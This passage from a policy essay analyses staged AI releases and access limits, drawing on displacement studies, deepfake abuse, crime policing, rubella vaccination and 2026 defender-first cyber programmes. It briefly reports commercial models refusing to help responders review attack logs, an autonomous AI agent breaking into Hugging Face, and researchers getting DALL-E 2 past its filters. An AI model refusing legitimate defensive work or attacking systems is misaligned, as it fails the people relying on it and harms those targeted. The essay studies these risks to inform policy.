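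Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) used Google's data on search interest to study the laws in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* They compared each affected state with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other states chosen to resemble it before the law. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the main compliant site were down 51%, while searches for a non-compliant competitor were up 48.1% and searches for a common means of getting around the laws were up 23.6%. The similarity between the first two figures doesn't mean that nearly everyone switched, because each percentage is relative to that site's own starting level, and a search is not a visit. In the browsing records, only about a fifth of the time on restricted sites moved.

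Evidence about AI itself comes mainly from Italy, which banned ChatGPT for a few weeks in 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries, using their activity on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It estimated that Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then recovered, and it found a significant rise in the use of circumvention tools. The same two economists have since replaced that paper, though people often cite its 50% figure. The replacement, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), used data on more than 36,000 users. It found that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive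 at routine tasks.

*Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the ban, estimates that productivity immediately fell by 8.7%. It explains that such an estimate probably understates ChatGPT's value to programmers, because the average for Italy includes people who kept using it. But this average may be more useful to an AI developer choosing an access limit, because some people would get around that limit too.

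The Italian studies show that people adapt to a block within days and that the effect can differ in sign between groups. None of them measured a harm, so they provide no evidence about risk to others. There is even less evidence on limits for minors. Brown and colleagues cite work by Bursztyn and others (2026) in which Australian teenagers report evading their country's restrictions on social media. These self-reports establish that some teenagers persist, but they aren't enough to estimate s, which also depends on how many stopped and how many moved elsewhere. The choice of substitute probably matters more for chatbots than for video sites. A teenager who loses a chatbot with protections for minors might move to a companion app without them, which would put r above 1, or to a search engine, which would probably put it below 1.

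### Passing outputs and access on

Permitted users can share what a system produces and act as suppliers for people without access. The same condition applies, where s is the share of the barred group's demand that permitted users meet and r is the increase in harm from each item.

Suppose that 20 pupils would each have made a humiliating fake video of a classmate and shown it to 5 people, for a total of 100 viewings. The developer then bars minors, but adults make 4 of the videos at the pupils' request and post them where 30 people see each one, for a total of 120 viewings. A fifth as many videos are made (s = 0.2), but each reaches 6 times as many people (r = 6), so s × r = 1.2 and the classmates are worse off. If the adults had instead sent the videos privately to the pupils, and the pupils had shown each one to 5 people, there would have been 20 viewings.

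In this example, the victims need not use the system themselves. The most serious real case is synthetic intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of real people generated without their consent. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) traces its growth to 2022, when image generators became realistic and easy to use. Early misuse concentrated on celebrities, but later tools needed only a few ordinary photographs, which extended the risk to anyone with even a small online presence. The great majority of the images depict women and girls. Barring them from an image generator would protect them only if some of the people who make the images belong to that group.

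Kamachee and colleagues write that a substantial fraction of perpetrators are teenagers, many of them with little technical skill. An age limit on an image generator may therefore protect teenagers by stopping some of their classmates from making such images. Whether it does depends on what share of the images teenagers make and how many of those blocked find another tool.

Available counts show rapid growth but don't settle that question. Reports involving generative AI to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. These figures count reports, not victims or images, and they include other forms of exploitation as well. Kamachee and colleagues also cite the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and removes child abuse imagery, which recorded a 26,362% rise in realistic AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse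 between 2024 and 2025. The increase is not in doubt, but the percentage is so large mostly because the foundation had found so few such videos in 2024.

People who have access to an AI system can also extend it to others. Kamachee and colleagues describe a supply chain in which a few developers publish models, a larger number of people modify them, and others build simple applications on top of them. In September 2023, 34 providers of synthetic intimate imagery received more than 24 million visitors. Limiting access to technically skilled people would therefore have offered little protection, because a few of them can serve millions of others.

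People can still be harmed by other users when the developer hosts the system. In late December 2025, people misused an image-editing feature of Grok, xAI's model, to make sexualised pictures of others without their consent, at a peak rate of up to 7,751 images an hour. The developer ran the system and could have narrowed the feature at any time. The harm came from a capability it had switched on, and rules about the victims' own accounts did nothing to protect them.

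There is also direct evidence of displacement between hosts. In May 2025, after pressure from payment processors and new regulations, a large platform for sharing image models banned those designed to reproduce real people. Community members archived more than 5,000 of these models and uploaded them to a different platform, where some remained for nearly five months despite requests to remove them. The number of models doesn't measure how much people used them, and nobody counted how many people who had generated images on the old platform followed the models to the new one, so s is unknown here as well.

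Kamachee and colleagues argue that restrictions can still be useful after a capability has become available elsewhere. One of their examples is DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released in April 2022. OpenAI filtered explicit images out of the training data, provided access through an interface, and checked requests and outputs. Researchers later got the system to produce some explicit images, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make intimate images of particular people.

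Another example is Stable Diffusion, whose first versions were trained on largely uncurated web data. Stability AI filtered adult content out of the training data for version 2. When Kamachee and colleagues searched a model-sharing platform for explicit images, they found more than 179,000 results for the first versions and 128 for version 2. They also found 37,075 fine-tuned models labeled explicit for the first versions and 186 for version 2. After complaints from users, the company appears to have loosened the filter, and the next major version had over 300,000 image results.

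This comparison is good evidence that filtering made version 2 a poor tool for producing explicit images, although the model's design and the community's tastes may have contributed. It is weaker evidence that filtering reduced the total number of explicit images, because people who wanted them could keep using earlier versions. Such displacement would also produce a count near zero for version 2. The comparison does not include the total across all versions with and without the filtered release, which would show whether filtering reduced it.

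A better argument for restrictions in this case is that effort deters casual users. Kamachee and colleagues cite research showing that removing links to pirated films from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%, even though determined users could still find the pirated copies. If many makers of synthetic intimate imagery are unskilled teenagers acting on impulse, s may be well below 1 even though substitutes exist. A staged rollout could create some of this friction, but Kamachee and colleagues found no mention of staged deployment in the technical reports for ten popular open-weight video generators.

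### Turning to less protected people

Attackers can move in response to a restriction, just as restricted users and their suppliers can. A group without access to a system can't be attacked through it, which benefits that group but may raise the risk to those who still have access if attackers target them instead.

Suppose 1,000 organisations run the same AI agent and attackers try to hijack it 100 times a year, so each organisation faces an average of 0.10 attacks a year. The developer then withdraws the agent from 400 of them. If the 40 attacks that would have hit those 400 stop, the other 600 still face 0.10 each. If attackers redirect all 40 to the other 600, those organisations face all 100 attacks, or 0.167 each. If attackers redirect half of the 40, each faces 0.133.

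Any movement of attacks to the 600 makes them worse off, because the restriction removed none of their own risk. The condition s × r > 1 determines only whether the total rises, where r is the damage from an attack on one of the 600 divided by the damage from an attack on one of the 400. If the 400 are hospitals and an attack on a hospital does three times as much damage, r is a third, and the total falls even if every attack moves. If the developer instead withdraws the agent from its best-defended customers, the same movement raises the total. Taking a protective tool away from defenders also leaves people exposed, and the case for giving defenders such tools early depends partly on the same calculation.

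Criminologists have spent decades studying how much crime moves elsewhere when police target an area, mostly by looking at patrols at "hot spots", the street corners, blocks and addresses where crime concentrates. Critics of hot-spot policing said it would only push crime into nearby areas. Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019) reviewed 65 studies, 27 of them randomised trials, in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*. On average, crime fell modestly where the police concentrated their efforts, by 0.132 standard deviations.

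Forty tests also measured what happened nearby. In 29 of them, the surrounding area benefited, and the average gain was 0.086 standard deviations. Criminologists call this a diffusion of benefits. Offenders may not know where the extra patrols begin and end, so they stay away from a wider area. In the invented example, 10 of the 60 attacks on the remaining organisations would also stop, and their attack rate would drop to 0.083.

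A study in Jersey City was designed to look for displacement. Prostitution fell by 45% at one targeted site and drug crime fell by 58% at another, while the blocks around both sites improved. Fieldwork and interviews with arrested offenders confirmed that offenders had not moved into the surrounding streets. In St. Louis, researchers found no sign that a crackdown on gun violence had led attackers to switch to other weapons, as restricted users might switch to a substitute.

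The exceptions include foot patrols in Philadelphia, which reduced violent street crime by 23% but pushed some of it into neighbouring areas, though less than they prevented. In Bogotá, where researchers worked with 1,919 street segments, property crime rose more nearby than it fell on the patrolled streets. This was one of the largest experiments in the review, but Braga and colleagues question how it classified crimes and note that treated and untreated segments were often next to each other. In Camden, New Jersey, violent crime, burglary and drug crime fell near the target area, while vehicle crime moved there. In Newark, robbery moved but shootings did not. The violence displaced in Philadelphia does not fit the idea that crimes for profit move more readily than fights.

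Hot spots are very small, and crime might move further than the next block. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* reviewed 43 quasi-experimental studies of measures covering larger areas and also found that displacement was not common. *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* describes it as "rarely total". These findings can't rule out displacement that researchers didn't look for. Braga and colleagues quote an old warning that if displacement were complete, some of the crime would move to places and categories outside the study, or spread so thinly that ordinary variation would hide it.

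These reviews are a good reason to reject s = 1 as a default, but a poor source for the value of s in an AI rollout. A street offender has to travel to a new place and learn who is around, and many offences depend on a particular location and its customers. Someone who sends malicious messages to AI agents can probably change the list of recipients with almost no effort, and can often test which ones respond. Both differences favour displacement. Uncertainty about who is protected would favour diffusion, but a developer reduces that uncertainty if it announces which groups have lost the agent, because attackers then know which groups to skip.

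Crime can also shift to different times. In Newark, robbery rose in the hours when the extra patrols were off duty, even though most other violence fell in those hours too. A restriction can likewise shift exposure to a different time, and the best-known example comes from vaccination.

### Exposure that arrives later

Rubella is mild in children, but if a woman catches it early in pregnancy, it can cause miscarriage, stillbirth or congenital rubella syndrome, which can leave the child with lasting disabilities such as deafness and heart disease. One infection, like one dose of vaccine, gives long-lasting immunity, so a girl who has rubella at eight is protected when she becomes pregnant at 25. As *Introduction of rubella-containing-vaccine to Madagascar* explains, vaccinating too few people to eliminate the virus still reduces infections, so those who remain unvaccinated catch it later in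 life. Some women then catch it during pregnancy instead of in childhood, so protecting one group raises the risk to another.

A simple model shows how large the delay can be. Let L be life expectancy and R₀ the number of people that one case would infect if nobody were immune. In a population of constant size where people mix evenly and face the same chance of dying at every age, the average age at infection is about

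$$\frac{L}{R_0 - 1}$$

When the disease is stable, each case causes one new case, so only 1 person in R₀ can still be susceptible. Each year a fraction 1/L of the population is born, and these newborns replace the susceptible people who catch the disease or die. For births to balance these losses, a susceptible person's yearly risk of infection must be (R₀ − 1)/L. The average wait until infection is the inverse of that risk, or L/(R₀ − 1) years.

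With a life expectancy of L = 75 years and R₀ = 7, the average age at infection is 75/(7 − 1) = 12.5 years. Vaccinating half of all newborns halves the number of people each case can infect, so 3.5 replaces 7 and the average age rises to 75/(3.5 − 1) = 30 years.

The average age at infection doesn't alone determine the harm from a disease that is dangerous in pregnancy, even when that average is 30. In this model, about 9.2 of every 1,000 women aged 27 would catch rubella in a year without vaccination, compared with 6.8 if half of newborns were vaccinated. The risk falls because half of all women are vaccinated and the virus is rarer, which outweighs the larger share of unvaccinated women who reach that age without immunity. Vaccinating half of newborns raises the yearly risk only for women above the age of about 34. Partial vaccination can therefore more than double the average age at infection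 and still reduce the harm, depending on when women have children.

*Congenital Rubella Syndrome Does Not Increase with Introduction of Rubella-Containing Vaccine* (Frey, 2024) examines the same trade-off with a much more detailed simulation. Frey modelled a million people with the age structure of sub-Saharan Africa, introduced the vaccine in 2025 without a catch-up campaign for older children, and averaged ten thousand runs of each scenario. The table gives the long-run number of miscarriages, stillbirths and cases of the syndrome per 1,000 births.

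| R₀ | No vaccination | 60% of infants vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | about 2.2 | about 2.2 |
| 7 | 1 | 2 |

Vaccinating 60% of infants against rubella halves the harm where the virus spreads slowly and doubles it where the virus spreads fast. Where it spreads fast, nearly everyone would catch rubella before adulthood without a vaccine, so vaccination can prevent little harm but can remove a lot of natural protection. At R₀ = 5, vaccination doesn't change the average harm, but the harm varies more from year to year. The range that covers 95% of years widens from 0.3–4.7 to 0.0–8.2 because the harm is concentrated in fewer, larger outbreaks.

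In every scenario, the harm falls for around 15 years, then rises when children who had neither the virus nor the vaccine start having children of their own. An evaluation after five or ten years would therefore find only a benefit.

It is less certain whether this has happened outside a model. The *Report from the World Health Organization's immunization and vaccines-related implementation research advisory committee* (2024) says that a "paradoxical effect" may have occurred in Greece and Costa Rica, where routine rubella vaccination coverage was low and no campaigns covered a wide range of ages. *Balancing Evidence and Uncertainty when Considering Rubella Vaccine Introduction* calls the increases suspected and transient, and higher coverage later ended them. Health authorities have traditionally treated about 80% coverage as enough to avoid the effect.

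Frey considers that threshold too cautious, because the long-run increase requires high transmission, high fertility and well-connected communities to persist for decades, whereas the early benefit is certain. *Implications of spatially heterogeneous vaccination coverage* supports him with simulations for South Africa, where introducing the vaccine at the coverage already achieved for measles, which was below 80%, would probably reduce the syndrome by a factor of three over 30 years. So the vaccine usually helps, even though it is the standard example of a protective measure that backfires.

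The analogy to AI depends mainly on whether early use protects against later harm, as immunity does. Delaying rubella is dangerous because an early infection would have prevented a later one. A developer might bar 13-year-olds from a chatbot until they are 18, when most of them would have used it anyway. Unless earlier use would have made later use safer, the limit only removes five years of exposure and cannot increase the harm from the chatbot. Early use might teach a teenager to distrust flattering answers, but it might also create a dependence that makes use at 18 more harmful.

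Exposure must also be more dangerous later than it would have been earlier. This is true of rubella because the harm occurs in pregnancy. Toddlers who watch AI-generated cartoons, however, are probably most vulnerable now and will be less so every year. A student who first meets a persuasive chatbot after leaving home would be more vulnerable than at a younger age, with money to lose and no parent nearby.

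Finally, an AI system changes between stages, whereas the rubella virus will be much the same in 2040 as it is today. A group that waits two years for access gets a different product, which may have better safeguards or be more capable of harm. Delay can therefore raise or lower the group's risk even if the people in it stay the same.

The closest parallel to rubella immunity is probably practice at recognising fakes. People who meet many crude AI-generated images may become harder to fool, as OpenAI hoped readers would after GPT-2. If strict limits keep such images rare for several years, people who never used a generator will also have had less practice when access widens and convincing fakes become common. This could raise their risk, but only if practice with crude fakes helps people recognise convincing ones.

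## Does early access for defenders protect everyone else?

A developer can use a staged rollout to create a *defender-first window*, a period in which selected defenders have a capability before its broad release. The main examples so far are AI models that find security flaws in software, since an attacker can exploit a flaw and a maintainer can repair it. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both gave such models to defenders but not to the public.

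### Who got the models

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could use that flaw to crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), twelve organisations launched the programme of that name, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Anthropic. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access.

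OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, admits more people. A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Those in the highest tiers could ask for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests and can analyse a program without its source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) rejects deciding centrally who gets to defend themselves and proposes identity checks and other objective criteria instead. OpenAI nevertheless released GPT-5.4-Cyber first to vetted vendors, organisations and researchers, and also gave it to government testers in the US and Britain. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the limited preview of a successor that OpenAI opened in May.

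On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was expanding its own programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among those with access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

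Ten days later, many of the chosen defenders lost their access. The US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Mythos 5, the next version, and from Fable 5, a general-use model of the same class that Anthropic had launched three days earlier. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, Anthropic suspended both models for all customers rather than try to separate foreign nationals from other users. It later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations with the government's approval.

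By November the newest version was Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organisations can use. Everybody else can use Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the two share an underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or weaken its work in risky areas. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of the three tiers described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

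| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | The same kind of tests on critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques | Organisations | Up to 25 |

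Each tier is a user group with its own access limit. Anthropic aims to answer a Defense Access application within two days, but it sets no target for Specialized Access, which it reviews with the US government. A small clinic with no security staff is unlikely to apply for any tier, so it depends on other people using the model on its behalf.

### How protection reaches people without access

*Differential access* is the general strategy of shaping who can use a capability so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. A developer promotes weak capabilities to everyone and gives the most dangerous ones only to a few defenders. For capabilities in between, it checks who the users are and monitors what they do. The more capable the model, the stronger the evidence a defender must give that it can handle the model safely.

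Selected defenders protect outsiders mostly through shared software. If Mozilla uses Mythos to repair a flaw in its browser Firefox, everyone who installs the update is safer. In the exposure matrix, Mozilla's use of the model would have a negative entry for every group that runs Firefox. Anthropic considered this effect when choosing its June partners, and estimates that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A bank that uses the model only to secure its own network protects itself and its customers, but it may also push attackers towards organisations with weaker defences.

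Advocates of differential access acknowledge that it can leave other defenders behind. An organisation that the developer turns away becomes more vulnerable once attackers find a similar tool elsewhere. Those who most need help, such as hospitals, are often the least able to meet strict entry conditions. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools, but in June about 200 organisations had them. RUSI asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse those left out have.

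Safeguards can also exclude defenders during an attack. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The response team wanted AI to help review more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the commercial models it tried refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the work by running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, warns against drawing too much from the case because nobody has measured how often such refusals occur. The attacker was also an internal OpenAI research model running with reduced safeguards, so the case doesn't show that releasing a model's weights would have prevented the attack.

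Some organisations could benefit without getting direct access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes building the model into security tools that defenders already use. Anthropic now accepts applications from companies that want to sell defensive products based on its models, as long as customers cannot direct the model themselves. That could help the clinic if its security supplier takes part.

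### Finding flaws is faster than repairing them

An attacker can still use a flaw that someone has found but not repaired. In May, an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Some partners also repaired flaws quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Companies using Claude Security, a tool based on a weaker public model, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

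Repairs to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, took longer. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to write repairs. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number: many reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers customarily get before a flaw becomes public, some maintainers patch without announcing it, and maintainers were already overloaded. Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, found it strange that almost none of the flaws had been patched and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, 2026).

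Later figures can be used to check the first reason. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of flaws of every severity that its models have found in open-source software, and Openwall (2026), a security site, recorded what it showed in May.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

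The 90 days ended in August for everything reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches belonged to those early reports, 967 of the 1,596 flaws would still have been open in November, so timing alone does not explain the low number in May. Between May and November, reports arrived more than six times as fast as patches, and the backlog roughly tripled.

The backlog probably overstates the danger. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went directly to maintainers without an independent check and may include false alarms. Others concern minor flaws, and Anthropic can miss patches that nobody announced. The number of patches probably understates the danger, because a patch protects only those who install it, and the dashboard doesn't track installations. Meanwhile, attackers may have AI too. A joint report by three security bodies, cited by CyberScoop, concluded that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed"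 in the near term by attackers who use AI to find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

These figures show that the selected defenders found a great many flaws and that some companies quickly fixed their own, but none shows whether there were fewer successful attacks. The benefit has reached people who depend on open-source software much more slowly.

### Whom a restriction delays

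A restriction delays only people who cannot get the capability some other way. Commey's model is built around this point and has three groups: sophisticated adversaries, such as a state agency or an organised criminal group; opportunistic attackers, who mostly use whatever is easy to get; and a large, scattered population of defenders. When a developer restricts an AI model, sophisticated adversaries and defenders without access both look for a substitute. They might build or steal one, buy access through an intermediary, or wait for a rival's release.

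Each group finds a substitute at a constant yearly rate, now written s for sophisticated adversaries and d for defenders, so the average wait is 1/s or 1/d years. In Commey's baseline, s is 0.95 and d is 0.70, which are illustrative assumptions rather than estimates. Adversaries then wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43.

The model also discounts the future, so a year of access counts for less the later it comes. With a discount rate ρ, the discounted time for which adversaries have a substitute is

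$$\frac{1}{\rho} \times \frac{s}{s + \rho}$$

and the formula for defenders is the same with d in place of s. Because the value rises with the rate, a restriction gives adversaries an advantage in access time exactly when s is greater than d. At Commey's discount rate of 0.35, adversaries have 2.09 discounted years and defenders 1.90, a lead of about two months. This is an average, and in any particular case the defenders may still get there first.

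This result doesn't mean that the developer should release the model. In the baseline, after one year under restriction, sophisticated adversaries have a 61% chance of having a substitute and excluded defenders have a 50% chance. Immediate release would raise both to 100%, a gain of 39 percentage points for the adversaries and 50 for the defenders. But opportunistic attackers would gain the most, nearly 100 points, if they have almost no chance of finding a substitute on their own.

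The assumption about amateurs looks less reliable than it did a few years ago. Commey cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, at advertised prices. Those figures exclude labour and an attack's other expenses. Still, an amateur who can use a cheap open-weight model may not wait much longer for a substitute than a criminal group does.

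The order of the other two groups can also reverse. If defenders find substitutes quickly (d = 1.5) and adversaries slowly (s = 0.2), release adds 82 points for the adversaries after a year and only 22 for the defenders. A developer that claims a restriction gains time therefore has to say for which group, and show how quickly each group can find a substitute.

### Will defenders be ready in time?

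Selected defenders don't have to look for a substitute, but they do have to turn access into working protection. Let m be the rate at which they do so and T the length of the window in years. The window gives them a head start only if they finish before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer releases the model broadly. The chance that they finish in a short interval around time t is proportional to $m e^{-mt}$, and the chance that adversaries still have no substitute by then is $e^{-st}$. Multiplying the two and adding up over the whole window gives

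$$\Pr(\text{in time}) = \frac{m}{m+s}\left(1 - e^{-(m+s)T}\right)$$

The fraction at the front is the defenders' chance of finishing before the adversaries if the window never closed. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

In one of Commey's examples, m is 0.5, s is 4 and the window lasts a year. Defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months, so the chance that defenders are in time is only 0.11. Even an endless window would raise it only to 0.5/4.5, or about 0.111. The table compares this example with one in which the window lasts three months, defenders need about five months on average and adversaries need four. It also shows the effect on the second example of doubling first the length of the window and then the defenders' speed.

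| | m | s | T | Defenders first | Adversaries first | Neither before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow defenders, one year | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 11% | 88% | 1% |
| Faster defenders, three months | 2.5 | 3 | 0.25 | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| The same defenders, six months | 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 43% | 51% | 6% |
| Twice as fast, three months | 5 | 3 | 0.25 | 54% | 32% | 14% |

Doubling the window raises the defenders' chance by 9 percentage points, while doubling their speed raises it by 20. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore do more good by paying people to write and install patches than by keeping the model restricted for longer. Anthropic has funded both finding and fixing vulnerabilities, with up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

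An average wait of four months for adversaries is at the short end of an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute. Commey reports that in July 2026 the institute found that leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In the institute's 2025 tests, the gap was six to ten months. Anthropic forecast a slower pace in June, expecting many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. If adversaries needed 12 months on average, the chance in the three-month example would rise from 34% to 42%.

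But the gap between release dates doesn't measure how quickly adversaries find a substitute. Some of the evidence behind the newer estimate covers only a handful of simulated networks, and the institute considers that part weaker than its evaluation of 70 narrower tasks. An older model may be good enough for an attacker's task, but the attacker must also be able to run it. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its Kimi K3 in July 2026, but recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it. Getting those chips would delay a small gang, while a state that already had them could run the model at once and might have stolen a better one earlier.

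The formula also assumes that adversaries find a substitute at a constant rate, which doesn't fit a release gap. If they take four months on average, a constant rate gives them a 22% chance of finding one in the first month. If the gap were exactly four months, no adversary would have a substitute before a three-month window closed, and the defenders' chance would be 46% instead of 34%.

How fast defenders work is even less certain, and the available figures put the chance in the three-month example anywhere from 7% to 90%. From May to November, maintainers patched 532 of the flaws on Anthropic's dashboard, while the backlog averaged about 3,000. That is roughly 0.4 patches a year for each open report, and m = 0.4 gives the 7% chance. This rate is a crude estimate and probably too low for serious flaws, since the backlog includes false alarms and bugs that maintainers can safely leave until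 later. The 90% chance comes from Anthropic's report in May that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, which would put m at 26. But most of the serious flaws it had reported were still unpatched, so an average of completed repairs would leave out the slowest cases.

### Which release policy does best in the model?

Commey uses a fuller version of the model to compare four policies: keeping access controlled, giving selected defenders a window before publishing the weights, publishing the weights immediately with default safeguards, and publishing them immediately with minimal restrictions. The model adds up the benefits of access, then subtracts the harm caused by misuse and delay and a one-time loss because published weights can't be recalled. Commey assumes that the default safeguards deter some amateurs but that sophisticated adversaries can remove them.

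Under the baseline assumptions, a window of 1.72 years does best, slightly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Commey cautions against treating this as a recommended length because it is close to the model's two-year maximum. He then varied 13 of the assumptions together, including rates of substitution and the amount of misuse, and found the best policy for each of 2,048 combinations.

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it does best |
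|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window, then open weights | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

The combinations are spread evenly over ranges that Commey chose, so the 43.6% for safeguarded release is the share of combinations in which it does best, not the probability that it is the right policy. With narrower ranges, controlled access does best in only 7.7% of combinations, and with wider ones in 32.3%, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. The evidence about AI was the same in each run. The percentages also count negligible leads, as in 118 of the 642 combinations where the window did best.

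The patterns in the results are more useful than the totals. Controlled access does best in 2.5% of combinations when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it is in the highest quarter. Controlled access becomes less attractive as sophisticated adversaries find substitutes faster and as the benefits of wider access grow. Those benefits affect the ranking at least as much as the speed of substitution, although arguments about withholding tend to focus on speed.

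The four policies don't quite match what developers did in 2026. Commey's window ends when the weights are published, whereas Anthropic followed the restricted Mythos Preview with Fable, which it hosts and can withdraw. Hosting avoids part of the loss caused by releasing weights that can't be recalled, but it doesn't give defenders a copy they can run and adapt themselves, as the team at Hugging Face did. Commey's percentages are therefore of little use for judging whether Anthropic should have opened access sooner.

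### Attackers who hurry

Commey takes the defenders' speed as given, but defenders choose how much effort to make, and one that doesn't bear all the losses from a breach may make too little. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, models this choice with a bank and an attacker who both search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, while the attacker needs only one to cause a breach. Early access gives the bank time to remove flaws before an attack can begin, and liability for the harm determines how hard it works then.

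Gans finds that partial liability can be better than full liability, even though full liability would make the bank weigh all the harm that a breach causes. This is because the attacker responds to the bank by searching harder now if the bank is about to repair its flaws, since a flaw available today may be gone next month.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that stricter liability leads the bank to spend another $2 million on defence. Expected losses would fall by $3 million if the attacker kept to the old pace, but the attacker hurries, so they fall by only $1 million. The bank is a little safer, but society has spent $2 million to avoid $1 million of harm.

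The attacker has no access during the window and cannot respond by hurrying, so strong incentives work better then. The best level of liability therefore stays the same or rises as the window gets longer. In the main case Gans studies, where the bank's initial exposure is small, full liability is best if the window is long enough. But a long window also makes everyone else wait for a useful model. If that wait does a lot of harm, a shorter window with partial liability may be better, and in some cases the developer should release the model immediately or withhold it. When both sides have better AI search tools, staged access is best in more cases, but the best window is not necessarily longer.

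This suggests that the 2026 programmes need to do more than choose the defenders. The entry conditions Anthropic lists for its tiers cover identity, security controls and the applicant's line of work, but not how quickly the applicant repairs what it finds. The model fits open-source software less well, since stricter liability could drive volunteer maintainers away.

### Leaks and unequal protection

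Both models leave out leaks from the selected defenders. Gans's model excludes the attacker until the window closes, and Commey lists such leaks among his omissions. A simple extension is to suppose that each recipient has a 1% chance per year of letting an adversary in. The rate at which adversaries gain access then rises by about 0.5 a year with 50 recipients and about 2 a year with 200. In the three-month example, the chance that defenders are ready in time falls from 34% to 32% with 50 recipients and to 28% with 200.

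Admitting more defenders protects more software but may shorten the time before attackers also gain access. Hosting the model limits the damage from a stolen password, because the thief gets temporary use of the model instead of a permanent copy. Anthropic requires every organisation in its access tiers to use multi-factor authentication and to replace any access keys at least every seven days. The highest tiers also require background checks.

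Early access also protects some recipients more than others. Gans models a single bank, and Commey's formula describes one representative defender, so neither captures this difference. Suppose that half the recipients work at a rate of 5 and the other half at 0.5, while adversaries again need four months on average and the window lasts three. The fast half have a 54% chance of being ready in time, and the slow half have an 8% chance. The average is 31%, but an attacker who can choose among them will target the slow half.

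Patches can even raise the risk for people who install them late. A patch to open-source software is public, so an attacker can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Commey's model does not include this effect. By convention, researchers wait about 45 days after a patch before publishing details of the flaw, to give users time to update. A large company may update within days, but a clinic that updates once a year remains open to attack for months after the details are published.

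## How should the limit for each group be chosen?

A developer that gives selected defenders early access must still decide how much access everyone else should have. A stricter limit prevents some harm but also removes some benefit, and both effects differ between groups. Economists approach such choices by imagining a planner who counts the benefits and harms to everyone, including people who never use the system. No real developer is in that position, but the planner's problem shows which facts a limit should depend on.

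### Benefit to the group, harm to everyone

Let $B_j(x_j)$ be the benefit to one member of group j when the group's access limit is $x_j$. The planner chooses the limits that make this total as large as possible:

$$W = \sum_j n_j B_j(x_j) - \sum_i n_i v_i \sum_j K_{ij} x_j$$

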